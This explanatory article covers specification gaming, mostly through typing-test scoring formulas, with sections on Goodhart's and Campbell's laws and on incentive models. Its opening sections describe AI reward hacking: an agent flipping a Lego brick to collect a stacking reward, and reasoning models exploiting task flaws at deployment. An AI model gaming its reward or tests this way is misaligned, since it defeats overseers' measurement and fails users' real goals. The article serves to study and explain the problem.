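# Specification gaming in practice: typing tests and other scores that can be raised without the skill they measure

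## What it means to game a score

Some typing programs measure speed by counting keystrokes and ignore mistakes. Someone who hits keys at random as fast as possible gets a high speed from such a program, even though the text is unreadable. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this specification gaming. It occurs wherever people, organisations or machines work towards a numerical target, from school examinations and public services to simulated robots and language models that write code.

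The *score* is the number that someone records and rewards, which in the typing case is the speed. The *intended goal* is what the designer of the score wanted, here the ability to type usable text quickly. Many writers call the score a proxy because it stands in for this goal. The *optimiser* is whatever searches for a higher score. It may be a person at a keyboard, an organisation with a target to meet, a trained AI model, or an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely the optimiser searches for ways to raise the score. A typist who takes one test out of curiosity applies almost none, and is far less likely to discover that accuracy doesn't affect the score than one who takes a hundred tests with a job at stake and tries something different each time.

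*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking the bricks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm, which did what the designers had specified.

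The definition depends on somebody's intention, so a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high rewards would count the upturned brick as a success. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with Move 37, which startled human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win. They admit that they have no objective way to tell welcome unexpected solutions from unwelcome ones. This hardly matters for typing, since everyone agrees that the text should be readable. It is a harder problem in schooling, where Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity, life satisfaction and informed citizenship as possible aims and notes that they often conflict. The less people agree about what a score is for, the weaker an accusation of gaming it becomes.

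*Reward hacking* is a narrower term, meaning specification gaming by an AI system that exploits its reward signal or the test that grades it. The random typist therefore games a specification without hacking a reward. Usage varies, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms and sorts cases by where the flaw lies. In some cases the reward is wrong, and behaviour that follows the scoring rules does not serve their underlying purpose. In others the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or an omission that lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers need to replace the reward in the first kind of case, and to fix a bug or add a rule they had left unstated in the second. The boundary is fuzzy, as *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges, because the reward and the environment together make up the task.

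*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) classifies gaming by when it happens. It uses "reward hacking" for gaming that a model learns during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for later exploiting flaws in a task that a user has set. Habits learned in training may often cause the later behaviour, but measuring one does not measure the other. Two papers that report on "reward hacking" may therefore be measuring different behaviour.

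### Cheating, inability and luck

People can game a score without breaking any rule. For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched pupils use mathematics software that gave hints and checked answers. Some pupils entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number, or repeatedly asked for help until it gave them the answer. Baker and colleagues call this gaming the system. They distinguish it from cheating because it generally exploits a loophole, while cheating directly violates the system's rules. They give the example of the SAT, the American university entrance test. Companies openly teach candidates to guess better from the way the questions are built, and most people accept this, though they would not accept cheating on the test.

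Other writers distinguish gaming from cheating less carefully. Krakovna and colleagues give a student copying another's homework as an everyday example of specification gaming, though most schools forbid this and Baker and colleagues would presumably call it cheating. Manheim defines cheating as explicitly breaking rules but counts it among the ways metrics fail.

A case from the 1970s shows why it is hard to separate gaming a score from raising it legitimately. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the American social scientist Donald Campbell, describes outside contractors in Texarkana who gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most observers thought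 this scandalous, but Campbell added that people were still arguing about whether contractors should be allowed to coach children on similar questions from other tests.

The scores were equally worthless as a sign of what the children knew, whether the contractors cheated or found a loophole. The distinction matters more in deciding how to respond, because enforcing the rules can address cheating, but a loophole requires a better score, since it is hard to justify punishing someone who did what the contract rewarded.

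Gaming requires a good score and a poor result on the goal the score is meant to measure. A slow beginner who gets a low speed on a typing test is not gaming it, because the score is correct. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), which gathers cases from several existing lists, uses the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", although the same sentence describes the category as somewhat vague. The list therefore covers a program that collects the reward for stacking bricks without stacking them, but not one that stacks them badly.

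Gaming a score and lacking the skill can overlap. Someone who cannot type has the most to gain from hitting keys at random. The agent that flipped the Lego brick avoided the harder task of stacking it, and nobody can tell from the flip alone whether it would have learned to stack under a better reward. Greater ability can also make gaming more likely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way round a slightly faulty specification, where a poorer one would miss it and so end up closer to what the designer intended.

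Gaming a score is different from getting lucky. Baker and colleagues included the word "systematically" in their definition of gaming, and in the classroom they recorded it only when a pupil made several rapid wrong answers or requests for help within a twenty-second observation. A single blind guess that happens to be right does not qualify. A typist who hits random keys is gaming the test, because any letters would produce the same high speed and the typist will get that speed again tomorrow. A lucky guesser who takes a new test should expect a lower score.

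Repeating a test helps to distinguish gaming from luck, provided that the person cannot take it twenty times and report only the best result, which is itself a way to game the score. Repetition does not distinguish gaming from skill, because both keep producing high scores, so telling them apart requires measuring something other than the score.

### Two questions about any score

People often confuse two questions about gaming a score: whether the score rose without the skill improving, and whether trying to raise the score held the skill back. These questions need different evidence and can have different answers.

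An investigator can check whether a score rose without the skill by comparing it with a second measure that the optimiser had no reason or no opportunity to raise. In human settings this can be an audit test, a separate test of the same skill on which nobody's reward depends. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents. Each world has a reward, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures whether it behaves as its designers intended. If the reward rises while performance stays flat or falls, the designers know that the agent is earning more reward without behaving more as they intended. Few schools or employers have such a convenient check. An audit test is itself a score with its own faults, and it stays useful only as long as nobody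 prepares for it.

Finding out whether pursuing the score held the skill back is harder, because it requires estimating how skilled the same people would have been if they had never pursued the score. A gap between the rewarded test and the audit test shows that some of the gain in score did not reflect greater skill, but not whether skill improved more or less than it otherwise would have. To find that out, an investigator needs a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one.

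A score can fail to measure a skill even when pursuing it does no harm. Suppose a typist stops correcting mistakes after discovering that a program ignores them. Their measured speed jumps within a day without any new skill. But they may also enjoy watching the number rise, practise every evening because of it, and type much better by the end of the year.

Trying to keep a score high can also stop someone from improving, even when the score is accurate. A typist who uses two fingers may avoid learning to touch-type, which is a better method, because switching would lower the score for several weeks. The typist's gains with two fingers are real and the program records them correctly, so an audit of the scores would not reveal the problem.

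Gaming a score can make it less informative and also do harm. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Students begin to ask questions just to raise their grades. The number of questions no longer shows who is learning, and the pointless ones disrupt everyone's lesson. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) allows for both problems when it describes a metric used so heavily that pushing it further becomes "ineffective or harmful", though evidence that further effort is ineffective doesn't establish that it is harmful.

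### Who said it first

Campbell had already separated the two problems in what he called two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers usually quote the pair as a single sentence called Campbell's law. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, Chicago officials guarded the voting statistics with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell's explanation was that jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

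Goodhart's law, the one most people cite, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, especially for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart tells this history in a first-person account that an unsigned blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He states the law as the claim that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control, and calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

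Goodhart's version is about prediction and does not require anyone to behave badly. A forecast based on past behaviour can fail simply because people respond to a new policy. In the same account, however, authorities that have announced a target may be tempted to overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate so that they can claim to have met it.

Goodhart recalls making the remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia hosted the conference that July and published his paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", in a 1976 volume. A bibliography by the bank lists the paper as the first to mention the law. Campbell's paper came out in December 1976, but he had presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974, and earlier formulations of his idea go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence, and Manheim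 later wrote that Campbell seems to have discovered the concept first. Campbell probably did precede Goodhart, but neither was the first to notice the problem. Campbell himself cited studies from the 1950s of the damage that production quotas did in Soviet factories.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was writing about degree results. The more people come to expect a good class of degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had called this Goodhart's law. Goodhart had described a tendency in statistical relationships, but Hoskin and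 Strathern made an unqualified claim about every measure. Their claim is easier to remember but much harder to defend, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be worth having.

AI researchers' terms for gaming a score came later. *AI Finds A Way* cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues for the idea of reward hacking. In 2017 Leike and colleagues, including Victoria Krakovna, listed "reward gaming" as one of the problems that their simulated worlds tested. On 2 April 2018 Krakovna posted a collection of examples on her blog under the heading "specification gaming". The broader term suited the collection, which included evolutionary searches that gamed a fitness function as well as learning agents that gamed a reward.

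## Typing tests: the formulas and how each can be beaten

Speed in words per minute does not depend on how many words someone types. Wobbrock (2007), in *Measures of Text Entry Performance*, dates to about 1905 the convention that any five characters make a word, spaces included. Under this convention, a text full of short words gives no advantage. MacKenzie (2002), in *A Note on Calculating Text Entry Speed*, works through an example. A typist copies "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has 43 characters, and takes 20 seconds from the first keystroke to the last. The clock starts when the first character appears, so that character doesn't count, which leaves 42 characters in 20 seconds, or 2.1 a second. This comes to 25.2 words a minute. In general:

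gross speed = (characters in the finished text − 1) / seconds × 60 / 5

This formula counts only the characters that remain at the end, so a typist who fixes a mistake loses time and gets no credit for the extra keystrokes. A score that counts every keystroke is easier to inflate. In one of Wobbrock's examples, a typist presses 31 keys in ten seconds, several of them backspaces, to produce the 19 characters of "the quick brown fox". The score is 21.6 words a minute based on the finished text and 36 based on keystrokes, so the mistakes and corrections raise it by two-thirds. Wobbrock suggests using the keystroke count only to estimate how fast a method could be if nobody made mistakes.

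Random typing inflates both counts. Pressing random keys ten times a second takes no knowledge of the keyboard and scores 120 words a minute. This example is hypothetical, but the arithmetic holds for any program that scores this way.

A program could instead score only accuracy, the percentage of typed characters that are correct. The best strategy would then be to press one correct key and stop.

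### Counting mistakes

A rule that penalises mistakes needs a way to count them. The obvious method, comparing the typed text with the original one position at a time, can greatly overcount. Wobbrock gives the example of someone who should type "the quick brown fox" and types "tha quck browzn fox". A reader sees three mistakes: a wrong letter, a missing one and an extra one. Comparing by position gives nine, because the missing "i" shifts everything after it one place to the left until the extra "z" shifts it back. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2003), in *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, describe a similar case in which two mistakes are counted as six.

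Researchers therefore use the minimum string distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a grid, with a row for each character of the original and a column for each character typed. Each cell holds the fewest changes that would match the original up to that row with the typing up to that column. The computer works out three candidates for each cell and keeps the smallest:

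- the cell above plus one, for a missing character
- the cell to the left plus one, for an extra character
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus one if the two characters differ and plus nothing if they match

The bottom right-hand cell gives the answer. For "quickly" typed as "qucehkly", it is three, which few people would see at a glance.

The error rate is this distance divided by the length of the longer text, so "qucehkly" has an error rate of 3/8, or 37.5%. Soukoreff and MacKenzie explain that dividing by the longer text keeps people from getting undue credit for typing less than they should. This defeats the trick of pressing one correct key, because someone who types only the "t" of "the quick brown fox" omits 18 of its 19 characters, for an error rate of 95%. The best way to get a low error rate is then to type the whole text very slowly and check every letter.

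### Putting a price on mistakes

Most tests combine speed and accuracy, and the way they do so can change who wins. Consider three typists, none of whom corrects anything. A careful typist does 60 words a minute with 2% errors, a hasty one does 90 with 20%, and a random key-presser does 120. With 26 letters and a space bar to hit, the random key-presser gets one character in 27 right by chance, which is an error rate of about 96% counted by position. (The minimum string distance would be somewhat lower, since it looks for the most favourable alignment.)

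The careful typist is realistic, but the hasty typist is an extreme case. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which typists who did not correct their mistakes had error rates between 1.0% and 3.2%. The paper's own 168,000 volunteers averaged about 52 words a minute, and the fastest tenth exceeded about 78.

The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction for each mistake. The careful typist produces 300 characters a minute with 6 mistakes, so deducting one word per mistake leaves 54 words a minute. The hasty typist produces 450 characters with 90 mistakes and scores zero. RapidTyping, a typing tutor, uses a milder version that deducts one word for each word containing any mistakes. If mistakes fall independently, about a third of the hasty typist's five-character words contain no mistakes, for a net speed of about 29.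 The careful typist still gets 54. Under this version, further mistakes in a word that already contains one add no penalty.

Typing championships were far stricter. *An experiment to determine the effectiveness of forced correction of errors* (Gibbs, 1949), a master's thesis on typing lessons, gives their rule: divide the strokes by five to get words, then subtract ten words for every mistake. Even the careful typist would score zero, since six mistakes a minute would take off 60 words. Champions made far fewer mistakes. According to *Hossfeld Wins World Typewriting Title for Tenth Time* (oz.Typewriter, 2012), a post on an enthusiast's blog, George Hossfeld made 43,282 keystrokes and 31 mistakes in an hour at the 1937 championship in Toronto. That is 8,656 words, minus 310 for mistakes, or 139 a minute, which was his official score. Under this rule, typing ten words a minute faster raises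 the score only if it adds less than one mistake a minute, so the best strategy is to stay at a speed that produces almost no mistakes.

Gibbs objects that a fixed deduction ignores both the typist's speed and the kind of mistake. He cites an experiment by Noble Morrison, who sent 300 sets of business letters, with one mistake in each letter, to correspondents and executives, who sorted them into letters fit to post, fit to post after correction, and unfit to post. The 107 sets that came back showed that some typing mistakes matter much more than others. Gibbs also reports a study by Florence Bailey, who gave 100 typists a ten-minute copying test and found that speed and accuracy were poor predictors of how highly their employers rated them. Even a score that nobody could game might therefore be a poor measure of how good someone is at the job.

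*Adjusted speed* takes off a percentage instead of a fixed number of words. Wobbrock gives the formula as:

adjusted speed = gross speed × (1 − U)^a

Here U is the uncorrected error rate, from 0 to 1, and the exponent a sets how harsh the penalty is. Researchers usually set a to 1, so a typist with 10% errors keeps 90% of their speed. At a = 2 the same typist keeps 81%.

| Score | Careful typist | Hasty typist | Random key-presser |
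|---|---|---|---|
| Gross speed (words per minute) | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| One word off per mistake | 54 | 0 | below 0 |
| Adjusted speed, a = 1 | 58.8 | 72 | 4.4 |
| Adjusted speed, a = 2 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted speed, a = 3 | 56.5 | 46.1 | 0.0 |

The hasty typist wins easily at a = 1, and the careful one wins at a = 3. They tie when 60 × 0.98^a equals 90 × 0.80^a. Rearranging gives (0.98/0.80)^a = 90/60, and taking logarithms gives:

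a = ln(90/60) / ln(0.98/0.80) = 0.405 / 0.203 ≈ 2.0

A random key-presser scores lower than a careful typist once the penalty a exceeds about 0.2, so almost any penalty is enough to defeat random typing. Under the usual penalty, though, a typist can still raise their score by rushing.

The formula doesn't determine what the exponent a should be. Wobbrock concedes that adjusted speed is "rather arbitrary", and Zhang, Zhai and Wobbrock (2019), in *Text Entry Throughput*, ask why an error rate of 5% should reduce a typist's speed by exactly 5%. The right exponent depends on what the text is for. Suppose somebody has to correct every mistake afterwards, and each takes half a second to find and fix. The hasty typist leaves 90 mistakes per minute of typing, which take another 45 seconds to correct and bring the overall speed down to 51 words a minute. The careful typist's speed falls only to 57,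 so the formula with an exponent of 1 ranks the two typists in the wrong order when the text has to be correct. The hasty typist would be faster overall only if each correction took less than about 0.37 seconds, and most people couldn't even find a mistake that quickly.

An exponent of 1 also discourages people from correcting their mistakes as they type. Fixing a mistake immediately takes two extra keystrokes, a backspace and the right letter, while leaving it in lowers the score about as much as *a* extra keystrokes would, where *a* is the exponent. When *a* = 1, leaving the mistake therefore gives a higher score. When *a* = 2, the choice makes almost no difference, and when *a* = 3, correcting the mistake raises the score if the typist notices it quickly.

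Someone with no typing skill could also score well at a = 1 by holding down the space bar. Spaces make up about 18% of English text, according to the frequencies that Zhang and colleagues use. On a keyboard that repeats a held key thirty times a second, this would produce 360 words a minute, with about 18% of the characters correct. The adjusted speed would be 66 words a minute at a = 1, higher than the careful typist's, and 12 at a = 2.

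Some contests also exclude anyone who makes too many mistakes. The JCR, a magazine for court reporters, gives American results from an online contest run by Intersteno, an international keyboarding organisation. Entrants typed for ten minutes and could have an error rate of no more than 0.5%, which would rule out even the careful typist. If the limit were the only penalty, entrants would do best by typing as fast as they could while staying just below it, but this contest evidently penalised mistakes below the limit too. Sean Wrona came second with 808 strokes a minute and 2 mistakes, while Jerry Lefler came fifth with 854 strokes a minute and 32 mistakes. Lefler typed 460 more strokes over the ten minutes and made 30 more mistakes, so if the contest deducted a fixed number of strokes for each mistake, that number must have been more than 15.

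### Making typists correct everything

Another approach is to allow no uncorrected errors. Wobbrock describes studies in which participants had to fix every mistake, and others in which the software did not let them move on until they hit the right key. Gross speed can then serve as the only score, because mistakes slow the typist down. Wobbrock warns that these artificial restrictions may affect how fast and accurately people type.

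If typing software accepts only correct characters, a user can guess each one, much as pupils using the mathematics program entered 1, 2, 3, 4 until it accepted an answer. But guessing at a keyboard is slow. Random pressing takes 27 attempts per character on average, or 4.4 words a minute at ten attempts a second. Trying the keys in order of how common they are in English, starting with the space bar and E, would take about seven attempts and could reach 17 words a minute. That speed would still fall within the slowest tenth of the typists Dhakal and colleagues studied, who typed less than about 26 words a minute.

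Forced correction is therefore hard to beat without skill, but it hides how often people make mistakes. Soukoreff and MacKenzie point out that typists can turn uncorrected errors into corrected ones by taking more care to fix them, and propose a total error rate that includes both. Many tests count only the errors left at the end. Key Hero's *Typing Basics · Keys zx./*, for instance, tells typists that they will incur a penalty for errors they don't fix.

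Gibbs's experiment shows how misleading a count of uncorrected mistakes can be. For six weeks, students in two typing classes at a Massachusetts high school had to stop and erase every mistake during timed tests, while two other classes were not allowed to erase. Gibbs compared 30 matched pairs of students. Among those who had to erase, the average number of mistakes left in a five-minute test fell immediately from 5.3 to about 1 and stayed there. It went back up to 4.5 in the final test, when nobody could erase, so most of the apparent gain in accuracy had come from erasing.

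The final test also put both groups under the same conditions, so it could show whether forced correction had improved students' typing. Students who had practised with erasing made fewer mistakes than the others, 4.5 against 5.9, but typed more slowly, at 33.5 gross words a minute against 35.9. After deductions the groups were almost level, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Gibbs had also assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between teachers or classes could have affected the results.

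Aiming for raw speed may not hold beginners back either. Gibbs summarises a 1944 dissertation by Viola DuFrain, whose students first tried to type fast, then tried to reduce their mistakes without slowing down, and then repeated the cycle. They reached a given speed sooner than students who aimed mainly for accuracy throughout, and DuFrain reported that they later cut their high error rates "phenomenally". But her students spent part of each cycle working on accuracy, and a program that always ignores mistakes gives its users no reason to do that.

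### Paying for speed or for accuracy

Zhang and colleagues asked the same volunteers to copy short phrases on a laptop under each of five scoring rules, which ranged from intolerant of mistakes to very tolerant. Earlier research had found that instructions alone were not enough to change how people trade speed against accuracy, so each phrase earned or lost points that determined a cash bonus of up to $5 per rule.

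| Rule | Points for a good phrase | What counted as good | Points lost for a bad phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely accurate | 10 | no errors and no corrections | 5, for any uncorrected error |
| Accurate | 9 | no uncorrected errors | 4, for 5 or more |
| Neutral | 8 | fewer than 5 | 3, for 10 or more |
| Fast | 7 | fewer than 10 | 2, for 15 or more |
| Extremely fast | 6 | fewer than 15 | none |

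Phrases that fell between good and bad earned nothing. Participants typed for two five-minute sessions under each rule, so under the more tolerant rules they had to finish more phrases to earn as much. Zhang and colleagues report 15 laptop typists in their description of the participants but 16 in their abstract and results. The men and women they list add up to 16.

As the rules became more tolerant, people typed faster and left more errors, and every pair of rules differed significantly in both speed and errors. The same people used the same keyboard throughout, and they finished within about an hour and a half, so their speeds rose because the payment had changed rather than because they had become better typists.

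Participants did not find it easy to ignore mistakes, even when doing so was to their advantage. Most tended to correct nearly everything, and they felt uncomfortable at first about leaving errors in. They also struggled to type differently under the two fastest rules. Under the most tolerant rule, a participant could have earned full points by typing only a little more than half of each phrase, because the phrases averaged about 30 characters and a missing character counts as one mistake. The instructions did, however, ask people to keep following the text.

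Zhang and colleagues compared how much each measure varied between rules using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 1.05 for the error rate, 0.13 for gross speed and 0.04 for adjusted speed with a = 1. Adjusted speed was much steadier than gross speed, but it still tended to rise as people hurried, and it was significantly higher under the fast rule than under the accurate one. Real typists also gained from haste, but by less than the hasty typist in the worked example, whose adjusted speed at a = 1 was 22% higher than the careful typist's.

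### Throughput

The steadiest measure in the experiment was *throughput*, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves. It had a coefficient of variation of 0.03. Throughput measures how many bits of information get from the original text into the typed copy each second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The method comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who showed in 1948 that errors reduce the information received by more than the fraction of symbols that are wrong. If a channel sends 1,000 ones and zeros a second and 1% arrive wrong, it delivers 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong.

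For typing, the calculation starts from the 4.09 bits in an average character of English. It then subtracts the uncertainty that remains about the original character once someone has seen the typed one, and multiplies the result by characters per second:

throughput = (information per character − uncertainty left by mistakes) × characters per second

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a typist copies two phrases with 46 characters right, 2 wrong and 7 missing. These mistakes, in 16% of the characters, reduce the information by 21%, from 4.09 to 3.24 bits per character. At four characters a second, the throughput is 12.95 bits a second, compared with about 16.4 for perfect copying.

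On the laptop, throughput was highest under the neutral rule and fell at both extremes, so typists could not raise it just by typing as fast as possible. It did not differ significantly between the accurate, neutral and fast rules. The result was less clear for 12 other people who typed on a smartphone. Their throughput tended to rise with speed, although it still varied less than the other measures.

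A hasty typist can still get a higher throughput than a careful one if the gain in speed is large enough. If every mistake is a wrong letter and all wrong letters are equally likely, the careful typist in the worked example has a throughput of about 19.4 bits a second and the hasty one 20.2. This reduces the hasty typist's lead from 22% to 4%. The random key-presser scores zero, because random letters carry no information about the text.

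The results show that throughput stays fairly steady when people try to raise some other score, which is useful in a measure for comparing keyboards. But nobody in the experiment was paid for throughput itself, so the results don't show what would happen if people had that incentive and time to look for ways to raise it.

Zhang and colleagues closed one loophole in advance. Text in which all letters are about equally common carries more information per character than ordinary English, so an experimenter could raise throughput by choosing such text. In the blog post *Evaluating text entry on the information level using throughput*, Zhang calls this a way to "cheat" and explains that the formula therefore uses the letter frequencies of English as a whole, regardless of the phrases chosen. But someone who types the same easy sentence over and over still gets credit for 4.09 bits per character,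 even though the repetitions add no new information.

### Choosing the text

People who could choose their own text exploited this long before anyone measured throughput. Typewriter manufacturers employed champion typists to give exhibitions, where high speeds helped sell machines. Hossfeld won the 1936 Toronto championship with 131 words a minute over an hour. According to oz.Typewriter, on one day that November he typed 240 "short words" of memorised material in one minute at a Pennsylvania high school, and 246 words of a repeated sentence in one minute at a business school that afternoon.

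The shorter time explains only a small part of the difference. After winning the 1922 championship with 144 words a minute over an hour, Hossfeld typed 160 in a one-minute sprint from a set text (oz.Typewriter, *Order of Accurate Typists*, 2014). Memorising seems to have mattered more. In exhibitions in 1900, the typist Alice Schreiner reportedly typed 97 words a minute from unfamiliar copy and 144 from memorised sentences (oz.Typewriter, 2019).

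Some of the gain may come from how exhibitors counted words. If they counted actual words instead of groups of five strokes, short words would have raised the total considerably. *Champion Typist Demonstrates Here*, an undated press report from Utah Digital Newspapers, describes the champion William Oswald typing a familiar sentence at an average of 12½ strokes a second. That is 150 five-stroke words a minute, only slightly more than the 144 that Hossfeld averaged before deductions over an hour of championship typing in 1937. The exhibition speeds are therefore weak evidence of how much memorising helps, but they show that a typist could get a much higher number by changing the text and perhaps the definition of a word.

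Contest organisers prevented this by choosing the text themselves. Papers Past's *Typewriting Contests*, a 1932 report from New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, describes a provincial championship in which everyone typed from "unknown matter" and lost seven words per mistake. Eva Graham, the 16-year-old winner, typed 2,370 words in half an hour with 31 mistakes, which left 2,153, or 71.8 a minute. With the ten-word penalty used in the international championships, her score would have been 68.7 words a minute.

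Different penalties also make championship records hard to compare. Albert Tangora scored 147 words a minute over an hour in 1923 and 142 in 1941, both on manual typewriters. oz.Typewriter's *Typewriter Wizard Albert Tangora* (2019) notes that the scoring system changed in 1924. The older penalty appears to have been about half as large. In October 1917 Tangora typed 119 words a minute with 27 mistakes and scored 110. If that contest lasted 15 minutes, as his previous one had, he lost five words per mistake. His 1941 performance may have been the better one, since the penalty was probably larger by then. When he died in 1978, newspapers reported that the 147 was still in the *Guinness Book of World Records*.

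By then Guinness also listed Barbara Blackburn, whom it later credited with typing 150 words a minute for 50 minutes on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from the standard one. Her entry was based on a letter from a promoter of that keyboard, not an official test. Guinness removed her records in the mid-1980s, saying that nobody could accurately compare speeds on electric and computer-driven machines. Zaltzman (2018) recounts in *WPM*, a podcast episode about typing champions, that Guinness had dropped the category by 2018.

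## Formal models: when raising a score stops serving the goal

Most ways of beating a typing formula involve shifting effort from something the formula doesn't measure to something it does. Economists have studied this shift as a problem about pay, and AI researchers as a problem about rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the two problems as closely related. Researchers in both fields have used models to prove that, under certain conditions, raising a score must stop helping or start to do harm.

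### When one task crowds out another

Economists call the person who sets a reward the principal and the person who responds to it the agent. The principal can't watch everything the agent does, so performance pay has to depend on a measure of results. In the standard model the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of tying pay closely to results was that luck made the agent's income unpredictable. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

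One of their examples is a teacher. Tests measure how well pupils learn basic skills, but nothing measures how well they learn to think. The principal pays a wage plus a bonus at rate *a* on the test result, which equals the teacher's effort on basic skills plus random error. The best rate is:

a = (B₁ − B₂ × D) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of the same extra effort on thinking. D is the effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. It is positive when work on one task makes work on the other harder, for instance because the teacher is tired or short of time. R grows with the error in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk, and is zero if the test is perfectly accurate.

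Suppose the test is perfect and effort on thinking is worth twice as much as effort on basic skills. If the tasks didn't compete, the best bonus would be 1. It falls to 0.5 if the teacher gives up a quarter of a unit of thinking for each unit of basic skills, and to zero if the teacher gives up half a unit. If the teacher gives up more than half a unit, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would pay teachers for poor results. Teachers can produce them without any effort, so a negative bonus would not lead them to teach more thinking. The best choice is then no bonus, even though the test is perfect and basic skills are worth having.

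The formula can also favour test-based pay. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, D is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for basic skills alone. Supporters and opponents of such pay could therefore both accept the model and disagree only about D. The result also assumes that teachers would teach some thinking without a bonus. If they wouldn't, a bonus for basic skills couldn't reduce how much thinking they teach.

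In the most extreme version, the agent can move effort freely between tasks. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder enjoys working up to a point and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. A builder on a fixed wage will therefore divide them as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder will spend all the hours on finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best. This result depends on the builder's indifference, because a builder who took some pride in the details would give them up only for a larger bonus.

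Employers can respond by changing the job instead of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it helps to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and give the other tasks to someone else. Employers can also choose workers who care about what is badly measured. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) argues that a board can safely reward a chief executive for well-measured results if it hires someone who personally cares about the badly measured ones. An employer who pays for typing speed might likewise look for people who, like many of Zhang and colleagues' volunteers, can't bear to leave a mistake.

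### Distortion as an angle

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, the economist George Baker (2002; not the Baker who observed pupils using mathematics software) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the angle between two arrows, one pointing towards the actions that raise the score and the other towards the actions that serve the goal. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how to convert this angle into a share of the value that a perfect measure would secure.

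Suppose a typist can put extra effort into speed and into care. Zero means the typist's usual level, and a negative number means less than usual. Each unit of either is worth 1 to the employer, so the goal has weights (1, 1). The typist's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit costs more than the last. Net value is highest with one unit of each, when the work is worth 2 and costs the typist 1, for a net value of 1. The typist's pay doesn't affect net value, because it only moves money from the employer to the typist.

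Now suppose the score counts only speed, so that its weights are (1, 0), and the employer pays *s* for each unit of score. The typist adds speed until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at *s* units, and adds no care. The net value is:

s − ½s²

The net value is highest when s = 1, where the work is worth 1 and the effort subtracts ½. The best possible reward therefore gives a net value of ½, half of what was attainable. Under these assumptions, that share always equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 45 degrees here. A stronger reward lowers the net value, to zero at s = 2 and −1.5 at s = 3, because the typist is working far harder than the extra speed is worth.

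| Score weights (speed, care) | Angle from the goal | Best reward | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0.5) | 18° | 1.2 | 90% |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| (1, −0.5) | 72° | 0.4 | 10% |
| (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | 108° | 0 | 0 |

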